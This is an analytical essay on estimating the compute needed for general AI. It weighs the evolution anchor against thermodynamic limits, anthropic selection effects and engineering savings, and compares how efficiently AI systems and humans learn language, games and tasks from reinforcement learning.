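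Sempere doubted that the world would divide so neatly, since animals and objects move from one plot to another and everything has to stay consistent. Another reply pointed out that simple organisms process a lot of information without neurons, for example in their immune systems, and that treating this processing as part of the simulated environment makes the environment far more complex. The compute needed to simulate environments also may not fall as quickly as learning algorithms improve.

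Cotra had expected environments to take substantially less computation to run than the agents in them. She thought that for programs that play video games, the agent and the game take about the same amount. At that ratio, the environment would only double the total. Whether the ratio holds for evolution depends on how rich an environment is needed for intelligence to evolve, and Ahuja and Schmidt made little progress on that question after about 15 hours of work.

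The 1e60 FLOP in their table, which shows how high the estimate could go, comes from a blogger called Meandering Moose. He or she assumed 1e10 people with 1e28 atoms each, multiplied by a million to include other life and its surroundings, and allowed one FLOP per atom per second for 1e16 seconds. Ahuja and Schmidt think even this is too low, because atoms affect one another and the compute needed grows faster than the number of atoms. But the estimate is for simulating a copy of the Earth, and there is little reason to think a developer would need one. Shulman and Bostrom argue that a world designed to reward abstract reasoning would probably work better than an imitation of nature. They also considered letting simulated brains control robots in the real world, which would avoid simulating an environment but could take millions of years.

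### The thermodynamic estimate

The researcher Ege Erdil tried to estimate evolution's compute from the energy available to it, without counting animals. His starting point, which Ahuja and Schmidt set out in detail, is that any computation evolution performed had to run on the energy the Earth receives from the sun, about 4e24 joules a year. By Landauer's principle, erasing one bit at 3 kelvin, roughly the temperature of outer space, takes at least 3e-23 joules. That energy could therefore power at most about 1e47 erasures a year.

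Erdil then reduced this figure. The Earth's surface is about 100 times warmer than 3 kelvin, so each erasure takes about 100 times more energy. Each FLOP probably took evolution 100 to 1,000 erasures. Real physical systems use 10,000 to 100,000 times more energy than Landauer's minimum. Finally, most of the energy had nothing to do with evolution, so he divided by another 100 to 1,000. He ended up with about 1e36 FLOP a year, or 1e45 over a billion years. The total ranges from 1e43 with all the largest reductions to 1e46 with all the smallest.

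The energy supply is by far the best-known number here, and the reductions are guesses. In *Do anthropic considerations undercut the evolution anchor*, Erdil presents the result as a deliberately loose limit and says that a loose bound is easier to justify than a tight one for a physical process that nobody understands well. His limit may cover information processing outside neurons, which Cotra ignored, but it doesn't include the compute needed to simulate the environment. Simulating a natural process can take far more energy than the process itself, so a computer might need more than the Earth's whole energy supply to simulate what happened on Earth.

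In *Revisiting the Evolution Anchor in the Biological Anchors Report*, Ahuja and Schmidt thought that Landauer's principle was too generous, so they converted energy into FLOP at the efficiency of a human brain or body instead. Their upper limits were 6e40 FLOP for the brain and 2e40 for the body, both slightly below Cotra's figure. These results are hard to reproduce. A brain that performs 1e15 FLOP/s on 20 watts gets 5e13 FLOP from each joule. The Earth receives 4e33 joules over a billion years, enough for 2e47 FLOP at that efficiency. Dividing by 100 to 1,000, as Erdil did, gives 2e44 to 2e45, which is very close to his own answer and at least 3,000 times higher than theirs. The paper was also posted online with a warning that it was a draft and might not be fully fact-checked. Its lower figures are therefore a weak reason to reduce the anchor.

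### Luck and selection effects

Both Cotra and Erdil estimated how much computation evolution used on Earth, the one planet where it is known to have produced general intelligence. But evolution may usually fail to produce it. Even if only one in a billion planets with life ever produced intelligent beings, those beings would still see a history in which evolution succeeded. This is an observation selection effect, in which the way observers come to exist limits what they can observe. A developer who re-ran evolution once with the same amount of computation might therefore get nothing more intelligent than worms.

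How strongly the evolution of intelligence on Earth suggests that intelligence evolves easily depends on an unsettled question in philosophy, and Shulman and Bostrom worked through the two leading answers. The Self-Indication Assumption is that one's own existence is evidence for theories on which many observers exist. There are more observers if intelligence evolves easily, so this assumption nearly rules out the idea that it is extremely hard to evolve. The Self-Sampling Assumption is that one should reason as if picked at random from all the observers in some group. If the group is "evolved intelligent beings", every member comes from a planet where intelligence evolved, whether that is common or rare. Human existence is then no evidence of how hard intelligence is to evolve, and other evidence is needed.

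Similar abilities evolved separately in several lineages, so the path from worm to clever animal was probably not a fluke. The last common ancestor of humans and octopuses was a wormlike creature with a very primitive nervous system that lived at least 560 million years ago. Octopuses developed memory and tool use independently, as did crows, whose ancestors separated from ours about 300 million years ago, and elephants, whose ancestors separated from ours about 100 million years ago. A selection effect can explain why human ancestors acquired the abilities that led to us, but not why octopuses acquired them too.

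This evidence has limits. As Shulman and Bostrom note, neurons themselves may have evolved only once. All these animals might also have inherited from the worm some obscure feature that was very unlikely to evolve. And no other living animal has reached human-level intelligence, so the final steps to it could have been the difficult ones.

The timing of evolution on Earth is evidence of how many hard steps it involved, meaning steps that would normally take longer than a planet stays habitable. Suppose someone has one hour to pick five locks, and the hardest three would normally take one, ten and a hundred hours. Almost everyone fails. The economist Robin Hanson showed that among the few who succeed, the three hard locks all take about the same time, because anyone who spent longer on one ran out of time. The time left at the end also tends to be about as long as the time spent on each hard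 lock. The Earth will probably stay habitable for roughly another billion years, so the hard steps in evolution were probably hundreds of millions of years apart. With seven such steps, only 21% of the planets that produced intelligence would have done so as early as Earth did. Shulman and Bostrom infer that there were fewer than eight, and at most one in the six million years since the ancestors of humans and chimpanzees separated.

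The physicist Brandon Carter drew a more pessimistic conclusion from the same history. He thought intelligence probably takes far longer to evolve, typically, than a planet stays habitable, which would make Earth an exception. Intelligence took about 4 billion of the 5.5 billion years for which Earth can support life. But the typical time could have been anything, so it would be a strange coincidence if it were close to the lifespan of a planet.

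Even so, correcting for luck need not mean multiplying by the number of planets that failed. The AI researcher John Schulman argued that many separate attempts, of which one succeeds, are worth much less than a single attempt that runs for as many times longer. Erdil turned this into a formula using Hanson's model. If intelligence requires *N* hard steps, the chance of completing them all in time *T* grows as *T* to the power *N* while that chance is small. Hanson's model suggests that about one planet in 1e20 produces a civilisation that expands into space. To make success likely on a single planet, evolution would have to run longer by a factor of

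$$10^{20/N}$$

With Erdil's figure of about ten hard steps, that is a factor of only 100. With six steps it is about 2,000, and with three about 5 million. Ahuja and Schmidt give Hanson's plausible range as 3 to 12 steps, so this matches the table's upper limit of six orders of magnitude quite well. The limit isn't absolute, since a single hard step would give a factor of 1e20.

The correction to the anchor may well be even smaller. A developer doesn't have to evolve living cells, so it doesn't matter how lucky the origin of life was. Only hard steps after the first neurons matter, and the intelligence of octopuses and crows, which evolved separately from ours, suggests that there were few of them. Erdil also noted that if everything important about general intelligence appeared in the last few million years, it happened too quickly to have been a hard step and no correction is necessary,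 though he wasn't sure that this was right. The evidence supports some upward correction but makes the full six orders of magnitude look pessimistic.

### What engineers could save

Natural selection did not select for intelligence as such, and Shulman and Bostrom list many ways in which this made it an inefficient search for intelligence. Large brains use a lot of energy and take a long time to mature, so selection often works against them. In a dangerous environment, an animal may die before it benefits from learning. Much of the selection in any species is driven by unrelated contests, such as the one between parasites and immune systems. Evolution also keeps producing mutations that have always been lethal, and it can get stuck on designs that are only slightly better than their neighbours. An engineer could avoid all of this, for example with a series of increasingly hard intelligence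 tests. A good test might also take far less computation than simulating an animal's whole life.

Nobody knows how much compute these improvements would save. Shulman and Bostrom wrote that it could be "5 or 10 or 25 orders of magnitude", which would reduce 1e41 FLOP to 1e36, 1e31 or 1e16. The last of these is less than a minute of computation for one human brain.

Cotra's comparison of AlphaStar with one second of evolution gives a similar result for a larger model. Epoch AI estimates that training OpenAI's GPT-4 took 2.1e25 FLOP, which equals about two seconds of evolution. But GPT-4 learned from text written by people, who had already evolved, so the comparison overstates how much the training method did by itself. Marius Hobbhahn, another critic in Ahuja and Schmidt's review, thought evolutionary algorithms were so inefficient that the anchor should have a weight of 3% instead of Cotra's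 10%.

Daniel Kokotajlo, later of AI Futures Project, explored a compute saving of intermediate size in a 2021 thought experiment, *Fun with +12 OOMs of Compute* (OOMs are orders of magnitude). He imagined that AI developers in 2020 had a trillion times more compute, enough for a training run of about 1e35 FLOP. One of the projects he described would use it to evolve artificial creatures in a simulated world. That much compute is a millionth of the evolution anchor, so the designers would have to search a million times more efficiently than nature did, which Kokotajlo thought was plausible.

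Designers might be able to use a million times less compute than evolution did. Keeping 1e17 worm-sized animals alive at a time instead of 1e21 would save four orders of magnitude. If strong selection for intelligence made evolution 100 times faster, that would save two more. It is unclear whether such a search would still work, because a smaller population produces fewer useful mutations and no one has evolved anything close to general intelligence this way.

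Starting evolution from a later point would also reduce the compute needed. Fewer than 1e7 humans were alive at any time before agriculture. If 1e7 brains had each performed 1e15 FLOP/s from the split with chimpanzees six million years ago until agriculture, the total would be about 2e36 FLOP. Almost all of the evolution anchor therefore comes from the earlier and much longer history of small animals. A developer who could already build something like an ape's brain could skip that history, and pretraining on human data might be another way to avoid much of the compute.

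### An energy check

The search would be infeasible without savings of this kind. AI chips now perform roughly 1e12 FLOP per joule, so 1e41 FLOP would take about 1e29 joules. That is a billion years of the world's electricity generation, at about 1e20 joules a year, or all the solar energy the Earth receives in 25,000 years.

Better chips alone would not make the search feasible. At the human brain's efficiency of 5e13 FLOP per joule, it would still take 20 million years of electricity. Even at Landauer's minimum at body temperature, with eight erasures per FLOP, it would take about 20 years of electricity. Kokotajlo's 1e35 FLOP would take a thousand years of electricity on present chips. To fit the whole search into 1% of one year's supply, developers would have to reduce the total by 11 orders of magnitude, to about 1e30 FLOP.

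### Upper bound or central guess

Some of these corrections raise the estimate and others lower it, and most are larger than the uncertainty in the original count. Cotra believed that engineers could improve on evolution in fairly straightforward ways, but she left the median at 1e41. One reason was that she had probably left out some of the computation required, such as for the evolution of the cells that preceded neurons, or for simulating the DNA of animals with very simple nervous systems. She called this an "easy fudge". Another was that lowering the median by several orders of magnitude would have put the evolution anchor below her long-horizon anchor of 1e38, which she thought strange because the evolution anchor assumes a worse search method. She allowed for the possible improvements by giving her distribution a long tail towards lower values.

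Therefore, 1e41 is not a strict upper bound. The true requirement could be higher if evolution depended on a demanding environment or a lucky history. Cotra gave a 10% probability to needing more compute than any anchor predicts. She thought 25% was defensible, but couldn't see how anyone would defend 50%.

Evolution's total compute is also a poor central guess, because using it assumes that developers would be no better at producing intelligence than evolution, which wasn't directed at that goal. One commenter told Erdil that any theory based on this total fails to explain the success of deep learning. Erdil replied that the total is an upper limit on how much compute might be necessary, and Cotra never used it as her main estimate. He added that the growth of six or seven orders of magnitude in training compute over the previous ten years is little evidence about whether AGI needs 1e40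 FLOP.

1e41 is most defensible as a soft upper bound, a level of compute that would probably be enough for a search at least as good as natural selection in an environment that takes fairly little compute to simulate. Someone who thinks developers must repeat the outer search should choose a lower central value. Kokotajlo's 1e35 is a fair choice, since it requires reductions in compute that one can at least describe. The range around it could run from 1e31, if engineers cut the compute by ten orders of magnitude, to 1e47, if they cut nothing and evolution on Earth was as lucky as Erdil's model allows.

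## Measuring how efficiently present systems learn

Measuring how far present systems are from the learner that the lifetime anchor assumes requires comparing them with a person who reaches the same skill, which can be done in three ways.

The data ratio compares how much distinct experience the machine and the person needed, in words, video frames or games. The simulated-time ratio compares how long all their practice would last at human speed, including repeats. A model that reads a child's books ten times over has a data ratio of 1 and a time ratio of 10. The FLOP ratio compares the computation each performed while learning, and it is the one that belongs in the lifetime formula as the inefficiency factor. It depends on the time ratio:

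$$\text{FLOP ratio} = \text{time ratio} \times \frac{F}{B}$$

Here *F* is the FLOP a machine performs per subjective second of training, and *B* is the brain's rate, about 1e15 FLOP/s. Most artificial networks do far less computation per subjective second than a brain, so a system can need a thousand times more practice than a person and still use less computation.

Elapsed time is a separate measure that people often confuse with efficiency. *Learning to Play* (2026), on reinforcement learning and games, concludes that DeepMind's board-game program AlphaZero "learns much faster than human champions", because it needed days rather than years. But AlphaZero played tens of millions of games during that time, many of them at once. Someone who plays ten games a day for 20 years plays 73,000, so AlphaZero needed hundreds of times as many games to learn.

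### The data gap in language

A child takes in roughly 100 million words by age 13, with a plausible range of 50 to 200 million, according to *Reading Without a Reader* (2026). *The Holistic Storage of Verb+Up Phrases in Text-based and Audio-based Language Models* (2026) puts the total by college age at about 350 million. Developers rarely publish how much text their largest models train on, but *The data black hole at the center of AI*, an essay on the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel's website, puts it at tens to hundreds of trillions of tokens. At 1.3 tokens per word, ten trillion tokens is nearly 80,000 times as much language as a 13-year-old has taken in, and a hundred trillion is nearly 800,000 times as much. *Large Language Models as Proxies for Theories of Human Linguistic Cognition* (2025) calculates that a child hearing 30,000 words a day would need 821,250 years to hear the nine trillion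 tokens used to train LLaMA-3.2-3b, a small model from Meta.

These comparisons don't match learners by skill, however. No 13-year-old knows organic chemistry, contract law and dozens of languages, and much of the extra text goes into that kind of knowledge. The gap can be much smaller for a narrower skill. BLiMP, a test of English grammar, measures how often a model assigns a higher probability to the grammatical sentence in a nearly identical pair. *Reading Without a Reader* reports scores of 74% and 81% for two small Pythia models after about 3e11 tokens, some 2,300 times what a child receives, but this doesn't show that the models needed that many tokens to reach those scores.

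In the BabyLM Challenge, a yearly competition, entrants train a language model on either 10 million or 100 million words. *Findings of the BabyLM Challenge* (Warstadt, Mueller and colleagues, 2025) explains that the competition was started because language models typically need three or four orders of magnitude more data than children and still do worse on many tests. The third round drew 32 models and limited most of them to ten passes through the data (Charpentier, Choshen and colleagues, 2025, *Findings of the Third BabyLM Challenge*). On BLiMP, some models limited to 100 million words did about as well as a Llama model with 70 billion parameters. So for the grammar that BLiMP tests, the ratio of model data to child data is already close to 1.

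It isn't close to 1 for understanding. Every entry fell short of people on GLUE, a set of tests that includes answering questions about a passage and judging whether one sentence follows from another. A paper at the same workshop found that models trained on 100 million words were well behind children at working out what a speaker implies. The organisers also had to drop tests that relied on instructions alone, because models trained on so little data don't reliably show in-context learning (picking up a task from examples in the prompt, with no change to the model's parameters). Earlier research suggests that the circuits for in-context learning form only after 2.5 to 5 billion tokens. This matters a lot for AI that learns from experience, since in-context learning is the main way present language models learn anything quickly. Wilcox (2025) writes that the first round showed models can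 learn robust grammatical generalisations from a human-scale dataset, though not yet in a way that resembles how children learn.

These models take very little computation to train. One of the strongest in the third round was GPT-BERT, an earlier winner that the organisers retrained as a baseline. It has about 120 million parameters and was trained on 1.6 billion tokens, counting repeats. Training takes about six FLOP per parameter per token, so the total is around 1.2e18 FLOP. A child who hears 100 million words at three words a second listens for 3.3e7 seconds, during which the brain performs about 3e22 FLOP. The model therefore used about 4e-5 times as much computation as the child, though the child was also learning what the words refer to and how to speak.

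The third BabyLM round tested whether a model needs less text when it can practise and get corrections. It added a track in which a student model learned from the feedback of a larger teacher model. *BabyLM Turns 4 and Goes Multilingual* (2026), the announcement of the next round, reports that no entry in that track outperformed the models submitted to the 100-million-word text track. This result doesn't show that interaction helps, but it is weak evidence against it because only four teams took part.

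Children also seem to improve at learning as they grow. Frank (2026), in *Children, but not language models, show accelerating returns in word learning*, fitted a model of vocabulary growth to parents' reports on 1,841 children aged 8 to 36 months, in English, Norwegian and Japanese. In his model, the odds that a child says a given word grow with age *t* as

$$\text{odds} \propto t^{\kappa}$$

If every exposure to a word counted equally, *κ* would be 1, and doubling a child's age would double the odds. Frank's estimates for children run from 10.6 to 13.3, so doubling the age multiplies the odds by at least 1,500. A toddler may hear "book" thousands of times before saying it, while a preschooler may repeat "ibex" the day after hearing it a few times at the zoo. Frank then trained small language models on up to 24 million words of speech to children, about what a three-year-old has heard, and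 their *κ* stayed close to 1.

If that difference continues past age three, a comparison in early childhood understates how far machines fall behind adults. But the evidence is a statistical fit to parents' reports, and the models were versions of GPT-2, a 2019 design. The models were too small and saw too little text to develop much in-context learning.

Larger networks do need less data, and the brain's 1e14 synapses outnumber the parameters of any current model. *The data black hole at the center of AI* considers whether size could explain the gap and concludes that it couldn't. The argument uses the scaling law from DeepMind's 2022 Chinchilla study, which predicts a model's error *L* from its parameters *N* and its training tokens *D*:

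$$L = E + \frac{a}{N^{\alpha}} + \frac{b}{D^{\beta}}$$

*E* is the unpredictability of text itself, and the study estimated *α* at 0.34 and *β* at 0.28. When a developer splits compute optimally between network size and data, the size term is about 0.8 times the data term. An infinitely large network would remove the size term, so the data term could grow to 1.8 times its original value without increasing the total error. The data could then shrink by a factor of 1.8 to the power 1/0.28, or between eight and nine, which is about one of the three to six orders of magnitude that separate models from people. If the law holds at such extremes, closing the rest of the gap requires a different way of learning.

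### Games and control

Game-playing programs are closer to the agents that Silver and Sutton want, but the famous ones needed enormous amounts of practice. DeepMind said in 2019 that each agent in the first version of AlphaStar had played up to 200 years of StarCraft, and OpenAI gave a total of about 45,000 years for OpenAI Five, its Dota 2 program. (Cotra's totals, in lifetimes, differ from both. A lot depends on whether one counts a single agent or everything it trained against.)

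If a professional StarCraft player practises for 10,000 hours, AlphaStar's 200 years of play are about 175 times as long. But AlphaStar's training took only about three times as much compute, at about 1e23 FLOP compared with the 3.6e22 FLOP a brain performs in 10,000 hours.

Later programs sharply reduced the data ratio on simpler games. Researchers compare them on Atari 100k, a set of 26 video games that allows an agent 100,000 steps of play on each, or about two hours. Scores are scaled so that 0% is random play and 100% matches a human tester. *Mastering Atari Games with Limited Data* (2021) introduced EfficientZero, the first agent to beat the human score on this benchmark in both mean (190%) and median (116%). DeepMind's earlier DQN had reached a mean of 220% and a median of 96% with 500 times as much data.

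An average over 26 games can hide failures, because a huge score on one game can make up for a poor score on another. EfficientZero beat the human on 14 of the 26. Some games are still hard. The best agent in *Sample-Efficient Ensemble Reinforcement Learning at Scale* (2026) scored about 1,200 on Alien, where the human scored 7,128, and 292 on Amidar, where the human scored 1,720. On the scale from random to human play, those are about 15% and 16%. The human is also not a typical beginner, since *Improving Weak World Models Behind Strong Agents in Atari Pong* (2026) describes the standard reference scores as those of a professional player.

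Atari is still the best skill for working out all three ratios, because the human's practice time is known. *Mixture-of-World Models* (2026) reports an agent with a mean score of 110% and notes that the human player had the same limit on practice, so the data ratio is about 1. Agents of this kind store their experience and train on it repeatedly. If one reviews 1,000 stored steps for each new step, it gets 2,000 hours of practice from two hours of play, a time ratio of 1,000. Training took about 3.5 hours per game on a computer with RTX 4090 graphics cards. At roughly 1e14 FLOP/s, each card could perform at most 1.3e18 FLOP in that time. A brain performs about 7.2e18 FLOP in two hours, so the FLOP ratio is no more than 0.2 per card.

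A single skill thus gives ratios of 1, 1,000 and 0.2. The last ratio depends on Carlsmith's estimate of the brain's compute as well as on the agent. It would be nearly 20 if the brain's compute were 1e13 FLOP/s, and about 0.002 if it were 1e17 FLOP/s.

Minecraft, an open-ended game of exploring and building, is a much harder test. To get a diamond, a player has to gather materials and craft a series of tools, which takes experienced people about 20 minutes and 24,000 mouse and keyboard actions. *Mastering Diverse Domains through World Models* (2023) introduced Dreamer, the first program to learn to find diamonds from scratch, without human data or a specially arranged series of easier tasks. Every Dreamer agent found a diamond within 100 million steps, or about 1,400 hours of play at 20 steps a second.

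Its successor, Dreamer 4, never played the game during training and learned instead from 2,541 hours of recorded human play (Hafner, Yan and Lillicrap, 2025, *Training Agents Inside of Scalable World Models*). A network with two billion parameters first learned to predict how the picture changes after each action, which made it a simulator of the game, or world model. The agent then learned to imitate the useful parts of the recordings and to predict rewards. Finally, it practised by reinforcement learning inside this simulator. In 1,000 test episodes of an hour each, it made a stone pickaxe over 90% of the time and an iron pickaxe 29% of the time, but it got a diamond in only 0.7%.

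That was a large improvement on OpenAI's earlier agent, VPT, which trained on 270,000 hours of video and rarely got beyond making sticks. Dreamer 4 still learns much less efficiently than a person. If a newcomer needs 50 hours to learn to find diamonds fairly reliably, Dreamer 4's data ratio is about 50, even though it succeeds less than 1% of the time. One pass through the recordings takes the main part of the network about 4.5e20 FLOP, as much as a brain performs in 125 hours. Training may involve many passes, so the FLOP ratio is at least 2.5 and probably much higher. A side experiment may be the most encouraging result for learning from experience. The simulator responded to actions almost as accurately when only 100 of the 2,541 hours came with a record of the players' actions, so it learned most of what it knew from video alone.

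Other recent studies compare people and agents on the same unfamiliar games. In *Language and Experience* (2025), the median person solved nine of ten games within ten lives, and a standard deep reinforcement learning agent didn't solve any levels. *PlayTrain* (2026) reports that, with enough practice, such agents reached the human average on six of eight games, taking between 1 million and 81 million steps.

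*Reason to Play* (Botos, Kumar and colleagues, 2026) compared how 32 people, reinforcement learning agents and reasoning models played games. Reasoning models are pretrained language models that have also been trained to work through a problem in text before answering. The better ones needed about as many steps as people to win a level for the first time, while the reinforcement learning agents needed orders of magnitude more. People solved 75% of levels, the best reasoning model 65%, and a version of DQN, a reinforcement learning agent, 28%. The reasoning models had help from a text description of each screen and hints about how such games work.

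For *Learn2Play Bench*, Li, Qiu and colleagues (2026) wrote 20 text games whose hidden and often perverse rules make it harder to rely on earlier knowledge. In one game, stealing a colleague's lunch leads to promotion. Players had five or ten attempts at each game. The best human players reached an average peak score of 84.3, compared with 80.1 for Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 and 76.2 for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. These players improved faster than Opus 5.5 (7.3 points per attempt against 5.2), but they started lower and had a lower average over all attempts (53.5 against 61.0). Li and colleagues picked them for their high scores, so most people would compare less well with the models.

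On short text games, then, the data ratio for learning something new is about 1. But the agents kept what they had learned as notes and transcripts, with no change to their parameters, and five or ten attempts are too few to show whether this would still work after years of experience.

### Learning from a reward at the end of a long task

Developers now improve language models with large amounts of reinforcement learning, which gives the models very little information to learn from. Oxford philosopher Toby Ord measured how little in *The Extreme Inefficiency of RL for Frontier Models* (2025), published by the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative. In pretraining, by contrast, the model gets feedback on every token it predicts. Each token is one of 50,000 to 100,000 possibilities, so it can provide up to 16 bits of information (one bit settles a yes-or-no question with even odds). Once the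 model predicts well, each token still provides about three bits.

In reinforcement learning on a task that a computer can check, the model writes a long chain of reasoning and learns only at the end whether it succeeded. If it succeeds with probability *p*, the most it can learn is

$$H(p) = -p\log_2 p - (1-p)\log_2(1-p)$$

bits. This is one bit when *p* is 50% and only 0.08 when *p* is 1%. Ord estimated that reasoning models of the time wrote more than 10,000 tokens per attempt, and that tasks taking a person an hour and a half might need a million. The model would then get less than one bit per 10,000 or per million tokens, each of which costs at least as much computation as a token of pretraining. Ord put the overall loss of information at a factor of 1,000 to 1,000,000.

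He also listed reasons not to take the number at face value. The number is a limit on what a model could learn, and pretraining may fall well short of its own limit. Giving partial credit would add information. Learning whether an attempt solved the problem is also worth more than learning the exact wording of a comment on a website.

*How Can LLM RL Work Despite Information Theoretic Inefficiency* (2026) develops that last point into a reply. Reinforcement learning often takes a model from barely managing a task to near-perfect performance in a few hundred or thousand updates, and sometimes helps noticeably within ten. If only bits per token mattered, training the model to predict its own successful attempts word by word should work better than reinforcement learning, but in practice it works less well. The essay speculates that this is because the few bits in a reward all concern success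 at the task, while most of the bits in pretraining concern something else. It accepts that a few bits can adjust a model only if pretraining has already brought it close to success, so reinforcement learning could not teach a model language from scratch.

This reply explains why the method works, but it doesn't show that the method learns as efficiently as a person. Ten updates may involve thousands of attempts. *The data black hole at the center of AI* observes that a student tries a textbook problem once or twice, whereas a model in training may attempt each task hundreds or thousands of times.

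These figures give a rough FLOP ratio. Ord estimates that GPT-4 has about 1e12 parameters. A model of that size uses about 6e18 FLOP to write and learn from a million tokens, and a person who works on the same task for an hour and a half uses 5.4e18. Each attempt takes about as much computation for the model as for the person, so the FLOP ratio is the number of attempts the model needs for each one of the person's, which is in the hundreds or thousands. Ord's factor of up to a million shouldn't be multiplied into this ratio, because it compares reinforcement learning with pretraining and not with people, who learn much more from a month on a failed project than that it failed.

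It is less clear how the compute needed for each improvement grows with further training. Ord's *How Well Does Reinforcement Learning Scale?* uses benchmark data from OpenAI to estimate that 10,000 times more reinforcement learning improves a model only as much as letting it use 100 times more compute when answering. Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden?* (2026) responds that the data are thin. The shortage of information also doesn't explain Ord's estimate by itself. If reinforcement learning always yielded a ten-thousandth as much information per FLOP, every improvement would take 10,000 times more compute, but doubling the compute would help as much as before.

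### What the person already knew

In most of these comparisons, the person has a head start. An adult who sits down at an Atari game already knows about moving objects, ladders, keys and enemies, and has used a joystick or something like it. An agent that starts from random parameters has to learn even how to see. The two hours the adult takes to learn the game exclude the 20 or 30 years of experience that made this possible.

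*The data black hole at the center of AI* tries to answer the objection by counting a learner's earlier life as training. A teenager learns to drive with about 20 hours of practice. The essay estimates that Waymo and Tesla needed at least three or four orders of magnitude more data, even if all 16 years of the teenager's earlier life are included. This counts the person's experience fairly, but the companies also want a car that drives more safely than a teenager.

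Counting everything a person sees and hears greatly reduces the data ratio for language models too. The same essay estimates that a childhood's total sensory input is equivalent to tens to hundreds of billions of tokens, which would cut the ratio for frontier models to between 100 and 10,000. The essay doesn't accept this lower figure, because people who grow up blind or deaf miss much of that input and are no less intelligent. That is a good argument that no single sense is essential, but it doesn't show that a person could do without nearly all of them, so part of the reduction is probably justified.

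Some people also count evolution as part of the brain's pretraining. According to the essay, evolution more likely supplied the learning rule and the goals, which belong to the outer search, because the genome is far too small to hold anything like a trained network's parameters.

A fair comparison would give the machine and the person the same information about the task and require the same level of skill from both. It would also either include earlier learning for both or exclude it for both. *Learn2Play Bench* comes close to excluding it, since its players all know a great deal about the world and none know the rules. A comparison with the lifetime anchor has to include it, because the anchor's 1e24 FLOP cover childhood. On that basis, the Atari agent can't be fairly compared with a person. A 25-year-old brain has performed about 8e23 FLOP, over half a million times more than the agent,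 but it can do much more than play one game.

No one has reported running the proper experiment, which would be to train an agent from scratch on the equivalent of 20 or 30 years of varied experience and then measure how quickly it learns new games, jobs and subjects.

### The inefficiency factors this supports

Among systems with rough figures available, GPT-4 comes closest to allowing a whole-life comparison. Ord puts its training data at about 1e13 tokens, or 22,000 times the words a person encounters by college age. By Cotra's conversion for GPT-3, that is 3,300 lifetimes of reading. But its training compute was only about 21 times the raw lifetime total, because the network does much less computation per word than a brain. Like PaLM, GPT-4 wasn't AGI, so this compute ratio is a minimum for what the training method would need to reach AGI.

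For a maximum, suppose AGI needs as much text as the largest current datasets, a hundred trillion tokens, and a network that does as much computation per subjective second as a brain. That much text is about 33,000 lifetimes of reading, so training would take about 33,000 times the compute of the human-lifetime anchor.

| Evidence | FLOP ratio | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Atari agent, two hours per game | Up to 0.2 per card | One narrow skill, and the person's childhood is left out |
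| AlphaStar | ~3 | One game, and the person's childhood is left out |
| GPT-4 | Above 21 | Falls short of a person's full abilities |
| Reinforcement learning on tasks of about 1.5 hours | Hundreds to thousands | Starts from a pretrained model |
| Largest text datasets with brain-like compute | ~33,000 | No such model exists |

For AI that learns the way present systems do, a factor between about 20 and 30,000 is reasonable. Cotra's assumed 1,000 is near the middle of that range on a logarithmic scale, but this agreement is weak confirmation because both rely on the amount of text that language models consume. Developers have trained much larger models than GPT-4 since 2023, which raises the minimum as long as none of them is AGI. The first model that is AGI will provide an actual measurement to replace the minimum.

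Only results from single games support values near or below 1. These results show that a small network can learn a narrow skill with less computation than a brain uses. There is no evidence yet that one system could learn and retain thousands of skills and still use less computation than a brain, so a factor of 1 is for now a prediction about research rather than a measurement.

The evidence is most limited for the kind of learner that Silver and Sutton describe. None of these studies tests an agent over years of continuous experience, or on work where the result of a decision takes months to appear. The longest tasks in the calculations above take a person an hour and a half. If each attempt lasted a year and the learner still needed hundreds of attempts, it would need centuries of simulated practice to learn a single skill.

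## Deciding what pretraining on human data replaces

Most AI developers start with pretraining on human text, whereas the evolution anchor assumes they start from almost nothing. If pretraining gives a model what evolution gave animals, developers can ignore the anchor's 1e41 FLOP and plan only for the compute needed to train a single learner. If pretraining gives a model only part of what evolution provided, they still have to get the rest some other way.

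### "Crappy evolution"

Andrej Karpathy, who worked at OpenAI in its early years and later led Tesla's self-driving team, thinks pretraining is a practical substitute for evolution. In *Animals vs Ghosts*, Karpathy (2025) responds to Sutton, who wants agents to learn from experience without imitating people first. Karpathy thinks animals, which seem to learn this way, start with much more than they appear to. A zebra foal can run after its mother within a few dozen minutes of birth. It couldn't learn to do that by twitching its muscles at random until something worked, as a reinforcement learning agent does at the start of training, so evolution must already have set up much of its brain. Karpathy suspects that much of what people call learning in young animals is the brain maturing, and that the rest is fine-tuning of something that already works.

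An artificial network with billions of parameters also needs a starting point. "We are not going to re-run evolution," Karpathy writes, but the internet has a huge number of documents, and learning to predict them moves the parameters towards useful values. He therefore calls pretraining "our crappy evolution" and offers it as one possible solution to the cold start problem, to be followed by reinforcement learning.

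Suppose a task takes 20 steps, only one of ten possible actions is right at each step, and the reward comes only at the end. An agent that acts at random succeeds about once in 1e20 attempts, and until then it has nothing to learn from. An agent that already has a 90% chance of getting each step right succeeds about once in eight attempts. Karpathy ran into this problem at OpenAI, where he worked on an agent that operated web pages with a keyboard and mouse. He now thinks the project was far too early, because an agent that clicks at random earns too few rewards to learn. Developers now build such agents on top of language models, and they are much more competent.

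People who think a learner can do without human data often cite AlphaZero. It learned Go without seeing any human games and still beat AlphaGo, which had started from them. Karpathy replies that Go is a simple, closed environment. Go also has no cold start problem, because a beginner who plays against a copy of itself wins about half its games. Dreamer is a harder case for him because it learned to find diamonds in Minecraft, a much more open game, without human data. But Minecraft is still a game, so a computer can run it as many times as necessary.

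### Knowledge, or an algorithm for acquiring it

In *Andrej Karpathy — AGI is still a decade away*, an interview from the same month, Dwarkesh Patel objected that pretraining gives a model knowledge itself, whereas he thinks evolution found an algorithm that lets each animal acquire knowledge during its life. His reason is that the genome is too small to store a trained brain.

Patel put the genome at three gigabytes, four times its actual size of about 750 megabytes (6e9 bits). Several years earlier, the neuroscientist Anthony Zador had compared the genome's capacity with the brain's wiring in *A critique of pure learning* (2019), assuming 1e11 neurons and 1e14 connections. Picking out one neuron among 1e11 takes about 37 bits, so listing every connection would take 3.7e15 bits, roughly 600,000 times what the genome can hold. *Encoding Innate Ability Through a Genomic Bottleneck* (2023),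 a follow-up from Zador's laboratory, calculates a shortfall of five to six orders of magnitude for the cortex alone.

Zador calls this limit the genomic bottleneck. A genome can specify every connection between a worm's 302 neurons, but a mammal's genome can only contain rules for growing a brain. Zador thinks the limit may be useful, because rules that have to fit into a small space tend to be general, and general rules are more likely to work in new situations. For example, the visual and auditory parts of the cortex have quite similar wiring.

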